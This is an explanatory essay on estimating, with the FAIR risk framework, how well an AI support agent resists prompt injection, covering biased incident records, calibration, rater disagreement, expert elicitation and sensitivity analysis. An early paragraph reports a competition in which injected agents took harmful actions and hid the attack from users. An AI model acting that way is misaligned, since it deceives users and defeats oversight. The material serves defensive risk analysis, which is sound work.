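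The third row is less certain because an attacker can succeed by luck. If 500 dishonest customers each have a 0.2% chance of completing the path, one will succeed on average, but it would be wrong to conclude from that success that any customer of similar ability would probably succeed. The analyst needs to know how many others tried.

Public records rarely show how many attacks were attempted, and they also miss many successes. Suppose weak attackers run 1,000 campaigns in a year and succeed in 1% of them, while skilled attackers run 20 and succeed in half, so each group has ten successes. If victims discover eight of the weak attackers' successes and two of the skilled attackers', weak attackers account for 80% of the cases in the public record. Weak attackers failed 99% of the time, but someone who saw only the public record could easily conclude that the attack takes little skill.

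Reporting can also bias the record in the other direction. Researchers and journalists have more reason to write about an ingenious attack than about someone who asked a badly configured bot for a password. If they leave out enough simple cases, attacks on agents will appear to require more skill than they do. An analyst can't correct for both effects by raising every estimate or lowering every estimate.

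In the 2026 competition, between about 24% and 53% of the attacks that produced a harmful action, depending on the model, also met the conditions for the final reply, which normally included hiding the attack from the user. A company that relies on its users to report strange replies may therefore undercount the successful attacks on its agent. The participants were trying to conceal their attacks, though, and less careful attackers would leave more clues. Records of the agent's tool use could reveal some hidden attacks, but Dziemian and colleagues warn that these records are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

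## How far the estimates can be trusted

The analyst estimates the support agent's resistance strength at between 70 and 88. A second analyst might reach a different range for the same agent, and real attackers might prove both wrong. The FAIR Institute itself concedes that threat capability is an abstract measurement, not an empirical one, and elsewhere counts threat capability and resistance strength among the harder concepts in its taxonomy. After an attack, nobody can look up the attacker's percentile to check the estimate.

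### Complaints about guesswork, and FAIR's reply

Practitioners have complained about guesswork in FAIR since at least 2007. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on FAIR* (2007), a post on a security blog, discusses a FAIR example in which the probable frequency of an office cleaner finding and misusing login details is rated low. The blogger asked whether anyone had researched how often spies infiltrate cleaning crews, or checked this crew's background. A second post, *More Thoughts on FAIR* (2007), compares FAIR with a study of nuclear reactors that combined expert judgement with historical evidence. The blogger argued that FAIR's results are "only a feel-good exercise" because people who lack evidence don't have real expert judgement either.

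Brockway partly blames how companies are organised. The testers who simulate attacks are best placed to judge capability, but they often work in a different department from the risk analysts, who are then "likely just guessing". In the announcement of a later talk, *The Trouble with TCAPS* (2021), Brockway adds that describing a threat actor's capabilities simply as "Insider" or "Hacker" is not useful.

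Trevino, Mateski and colleagues, in a report for Sandia National Laboratories, are more hopeful. They observe that threats are easier to list than to describe, and easier to describe than to measure, but believe the problem is tractable.

FAIR's supporters reply that analysts should estimate in ranges, train themselves to judge their own uncertainty, write down their reasons and use data instead of opinion where they can. The FAIR Institute's standard does not require analysts to use expert opinion. Tucker argues that analysts can work with imperfect data as long as they are consistent and open about how they made each estimate.

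Using incident reports as evidence addresses the criticism that the estimates are guesswork better than the criticism that they are abstract. An incident report can show that a criminal group got past a database permission, but the analyst still has to judge what share of all attackers could have done the same, and few records help with that.

### Calibration and the wheel

An analyst is well calibrated if their 90% ranges contain the true value about 90% of the time. The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA)* treats calibration as a skill people can learn. It recommends starting with an absurdly wide range, such as 10 to 300 feet for the wingspan of a Boeing 787, and narrowing it step by step. Starting wide helps the analyst avoid fixing on the first number that comes to mind.

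The analyst then tests the range with an imaginary bet, which The Open Group takes from the author Douglas Hubbard. There are two ways to win $1,000:

- The true value falls within the analyst's range.
- A wheel that is 90% black and 10% red stops on black.

An analyst who would rather spin a wheel with a 90% chance of winning than bet that the range contains the true value is less than 90% sure of the range and should widen it, while one who would rather bet on the range can probably narrow it. At the right width, the analyst has no preference. The analyst can also test each end separately, and should be 95% confident that the value is above the minimum and 95% confident that it is below the maximum.

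Checking analysts' ranges against the true values shows whether the training has worked. If a well-calibrated analyst gives ten unrelated 90% ranges, there is only about a 1% chance that six or fewer will contain the true value, so a score of six is strong evidence of overconfidence.

Nobody can check an estimate of threat capability, given as an attacker's percentile, against a true value, as they can with an estimate of a wingspan. Analysts can practise on wingspans and hope that the skill carries over, but they can't score their estimates of the factor they most need to get right. They can score related predictions, such as how many hours a tester will need to mislead the agent or how many campaigns will succeed this year.

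A calibrated 90% range has a one-in-ten chance of missing the true value. A simulation that samples only within the range omits that possibility, which matters most when a loss depends on an unusually capable attacker.

### Whether two analysts would agree

No study has measured how closely analysts agree on threat capability for attacks on agents. The nearest evidence comes from CVSS, the severity score for software weaknesses. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to score four weaknesses each with version 3.1, and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

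| Metric | Weakness | How the raters split | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Flaw in Google Chrome | About 70% Network, 30% Local | 0.33 |
| Attack Vector | Flaw in Adobe Acrobat | About 60% Local, 40% Network | 0.21 |
| User Interaction | Malicious code in a link | 76% Required | 0.25 |
| User Interaction | Malicious code stored on a web page | 58% Required | 0.02 |
| Scope | Five different weaknesses | About 60% Unchanged, 40% Changed | 0.04 to 0.08 |

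CVSS 4.0 dropped Scope, but the other disagreements are relevant to attacks on agents. The raters disagreed about Acrobat because the malicious file may arrive by email and then do its damage on the user's computer. A hidden instruction to the support agent also arrives by email and takes effect inside the system, so raters could disagree about it for the same reason.

Raters who had used CVSS for longer were no more accurate, but those who consulted the official documentation while scoring did better. Personal factors explained only about 12% of the differences in accuracy. A company that wants consistent ratings may therefore gain more from writing clear definitions than from choosing its most senior raters.

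Participants also disagreed with their own earlier scores. When 59 of them rescored the same weaknesses nine months later, 68% gave a different severity rating. If changing one of the four scores was enough to count, and the changes were independent, each score had about a 25% chance of moving to another severity band.

Wunder and colleagues also describe two earlier studies. In one from 2015, 38% of evaluations differed in severity band from the US National Vulnerability Database. In another, from 2020, security experts and security students were more accurate than computer science students, but their scores still varied widely.

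Raters in the AIVSS study of payment agents agreed much better on the severity band. But a shared band can hide disagreement, because different choices on the individual metrics can lead to the same band. An estimate of resistance strength feeds directly into the calculation, so disagreement about it carries through to the result.

When analysts disagree, The Open Group advises them to compare their assumptions first, then break the disputed factor into its parts. If that fails, they should run the analysis both ways and see whether the result changes much. For the support agent, two analysts might agree on every step's rating but disagree on whether the steps need related skills, so one would put the requirement at 70 and the other at 88.

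### Expert estimates and observed attacks

Experts can agree on an estimate and still be wrong, so some researchers have compared experts' opinions with real results. For *Expert Assessment on the Probability of Successful Remote Code Execution Attacks*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2011) questioned fifteen experts who took part in a cyber defence exercise. Remote code execution attacks let an outsider run their own code on someone else's computer. The exercise fixed most of the conditions, and the experts judged how much three remaining variables mattered. They considered the attacker's access the most important.

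A later version, *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks* (2012), compares the experts' assessments with observations. This is the right way to test an estimate, because the experts and the attackers deal with the same network. But fifteen people judging one exercise can't show how well experts estimate attack success in general.

Weighting the experts can also improve their estimates. *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks* covers 16 scenarios for attacks on servers and eight for attacks on users' software, and combines the experts' answers using Cooke's classical method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. A company could do the same with its own staff, using test questions drawn from published results on prompt injection.

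In *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, Holm and Sommestad (2017) measured success directly. They ran an automated scan for weaknesses, chose ready-made attack programs to match, and made 1,223 attempts. Eight succeeded (0.65%), all using the same program. They concluded that attacks on servers were still too complicated for novices who could not adjust the tools themselves.

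An analyst in 2017 could reasonably have used that result to rate such attacks as beyond a beginner. By 2026, the low-skilled attacker OALABS studied had used coding agents to breach at least 14 companies. The two findings are not directly comparable, because Holm and Sommestad counted failures, while the OALABS case became known because the attacker succeeded. But novices failed in 2017 because they could not adapt an attack, and an AI model can now do much of that for them. All of these studies of attack success predate AI agents, so their methods are more useful today than their numbers.

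### A model built on attackers, attempts and steps

Murray and colleagues offer the most developed quantitative alternative, which doesn't use percentiles. They estimate the yearly economic damage from nine kinds of cyber attack, and how much AI assistance adds to it, by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage from a success. The choice of scenario sets the attacker's capability, using RAND's five levels.

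| Level | Attacks modelled |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing |
| OC2 | Data breaches; theft and sale of login details |
| OC3 | Denial of service; ransomware against small companies; ransomware against large companies |
| OC4 | Disruption of small infrastructure facilities; disruption of large ones |
| OC5 | Espionage |

Murray and colleagues keep only those of the 14 tactics in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue where a failure would stop the attack. When an attacker uses a tactic several times, for example by moving between many computers, the experts give a single probability that covers all of those uses. This keeps the model small but makes the probability harder to estimate.

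The first step is a baseline estimate of each factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. The figures come from threat reports, past cases and news coverage, and one specialist reviews each scenario.

The experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. The problems come from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities.

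Murray and colleagues asked 43 human experts to take part, and nine agreed. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their answers and estimated again, a procedure known as a Delphi study. The nine experts covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, because it alone required about 50 estimates from each person.

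For the other scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates by simulating five security specialists with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

A Monte Carlo simulation estimates the uncertainty, using a probability distribution fitted to each expert's answer for each factor. Each run draws every factor from one expert's distributions, because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about all of them. Mixing experts within a run would average out their differences and make the total look more certain than it is.

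The results suggest that the best AI of late 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. No single factor was responsible for the increases. Expected damage fell in the espionage scenario and in ransomware against large companies, but part of that fall is an artefact. The baseline estimates allowed for rare, very high values, while the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowered the average.

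The comparison between simulated experts and nine human experts is more useful for judging trust, although it measures agreement rather than accuracy. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times higher. This suggests that language models may give a FAIR analyst some help in estimating susceptibility, but much less in estimating threat event frequency.

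The human experts' estimates also had weaknesses. Experts who judge their own uncertainty well should give wider ranges when their estimates are further from the group's average. The correlation between range width and distance from the average was 0.38 on average, but ranged from 0.08 to 0.80 across experts. One expert gave a figure for AI-assisted attacks that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline.

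Murray and colleagues also tested their review process in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They replaced three estimates in one scenario with false ones, rewrote the reasons to match, and warned the reviewing expert that some values might be false. In all three cases, the expert's feedback was closer to the original estimate than to the false one. This is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer who had been warned. Without a warning, a reviewer who sees a finished model may shift their own estimates towards the model's, a risk that Murray and colleagues acknowledge.

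They advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and their scenarios concern attackers who use AI rather than attacks on a company's agent. An analyst can still borrow their units, which are attackers, attempts, successes and dollars. People can in principle count these and so find out that an estimate was wrong, but good records of failed attempts are rare.

### Thresholds stated as probabilities

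An estimate is only useful if it can change a decision, which requires someone to decide how much risk is too much. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the thresholds that AI developers had set for cyber risk in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. Amazon and Microsoft define theirs partly by the skill of the attacker the model helps, but they describe that skill in words rather than numbers. Amazon's threshold refers to a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of cyber attacks. An analyst can't tell whether that means the 50th percentile of attacker skill or the 80th. On the support agent's path, an attacker at the 50th percentile would fail, while one at the 80th would have a better than even chance of succeeding.

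Jackson and colleagues propose basing quantitative thresholds on Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables leading to it. An analyst with new evidence about one variable can update the rest. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with AI-assisted phishing but don't propose a definitive threshold.

Whether an agent meets a threshold of this kind can depend on how the simulation treats uncertainty about its resistance strength. Suppose the company expects 20 campaigns a year against its support agent, 95% of them from dishonest customers and 5% from organised data thieves, and will accept no more than a 5% chance of having more than three losses in a year. The agent's resistance strength is between 70 and 88. If the simulation draws a new strength for every campaign, the chance of more than three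 losses is about 3%, and the agent passes. If it draws one strength for the whole year, the chance is about 9%, and the agent fails, even though both methods give an average of 1.2 losses a year. The second method is the right one when the strength is fixed but unknown.

### Which input matters most

The table gives a sensitivity analysis, which varies one input at a time to see how much the result changes. It uses the same mix of attackers, with dishonest customers at 50 to 75 and data thieves at 70 to 95. Every distribution is flat unless marked otherwise.

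| Change | Susceptibility to customers | Susceptibility to thieves | Losses per 100 campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 64% | 5.8 |
| Resistance strength 10 points lower | 25% | 93% | 28 |
| Resistance strength 10 points higher | 0% | 25% | 1.3 |
| Same ranges, but every distribution peaks in the middle | 0.2% | 70% | 3.7 |
| Thieves run 10 campaigns in 100 instead of 5 | 2.8% | 64% | 8.9 |

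Raising or lowering resistance strength by ten points changes the expected losses by a factor of nearly five. To change the losses as much, an error in the number of campaigns would have to be as large as expecting 20 when the true number was nearly 100. Replacing the flat distributions with triangular ones lowers the expected losses by only about a third.

For the thieves there is a simple reason why shape matters so little. Their capability is spread evenly over a range that covers every possible resistance strength, so only the average strength counts:

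Susceptibility = (95 − average RS) / 25

The average is 79, which gives 64%. Any other distribution between 70 and 88 with the same average also gives exactly 64%, but changing the average by one point changes the result by four percentage points.

The shape of the capability distribution matters more in the tail. Only the most capable dishonest customers could get through, and a distribution that peaks in the middle makes them rarer. With that distribution, susceptibility to customers falls from 2.8% to 0.2%, which is a large proportional change but a small one in percentage points. If the company faced only dishonest customers, the analyst would have to model the tail more carefully.

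The analyst's time is therefore best spent on whatever could change the estimate of resistance strength. For the support agent, that means finding out whether one general ability is enough for every step. If it is, the strength is 70 and the company should expect 24 losses in 100 campaigns. If the writing and database skills are unrelated, the strength is 88 and the expected losses fall to 1.4 in 100. Asking a few testers who are good at one skill to try the other would improve the estimate more than further statistical refinement.

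When a company builds several agents on the same model, an analyst who overrates that model's resistance to injection will make the same mistake for every agent, so the company can't rely on the errors to cancel out. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) shows that when many agents share a model, they also share a risk that adding more agents does not reduce. The paper's parameters are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee describe calibration to real deployment data as the central open problem.

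### Checks an analyst can run

The analyst should write down a prediction before a red team starts work, because almost any result can seem to fit an estimate afterwards. The range of 70 to 88 is probably wrong if a tester at the 60th percentile succeeds, or one at the 95th fails, with the time and number of attempts the analyst assumed. Either result from a tester at about the 79th percentile would fit the range and roughly halve it. The testers' percentiles are also estimates, so a single surprising result might mean the company misjudged the tester.

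Once the agent has been running for a while, the analyst can compare the prediction with the record of attempts and successes. In the earlier example of six losses in 50 campaigns, the loss rate was probably between 6% and 22%. With this mix of attackers, that corresponds to strengths between 70.5 and 74.5, so the data from 50 campaigns narrow the range from 18 points to four.

That narrow range still depends on the assumed capability of the attackers. The record is enough to forecast losses from the same attackers, but not to predict how the agent would perform against a different group.

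Every estimate should also have an expiry date. Three months is a reasonable default, because the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows by more than half in that time, at the rate the AI Security Institute estimated. The estimate should expire early if the company changes the agent's model, tools or permissions, or if someone publishes a working attack on a similar agent. When an estimate expires, the analyst can repeat the tests that supported it, starting with the least capable tester whose attack failed.
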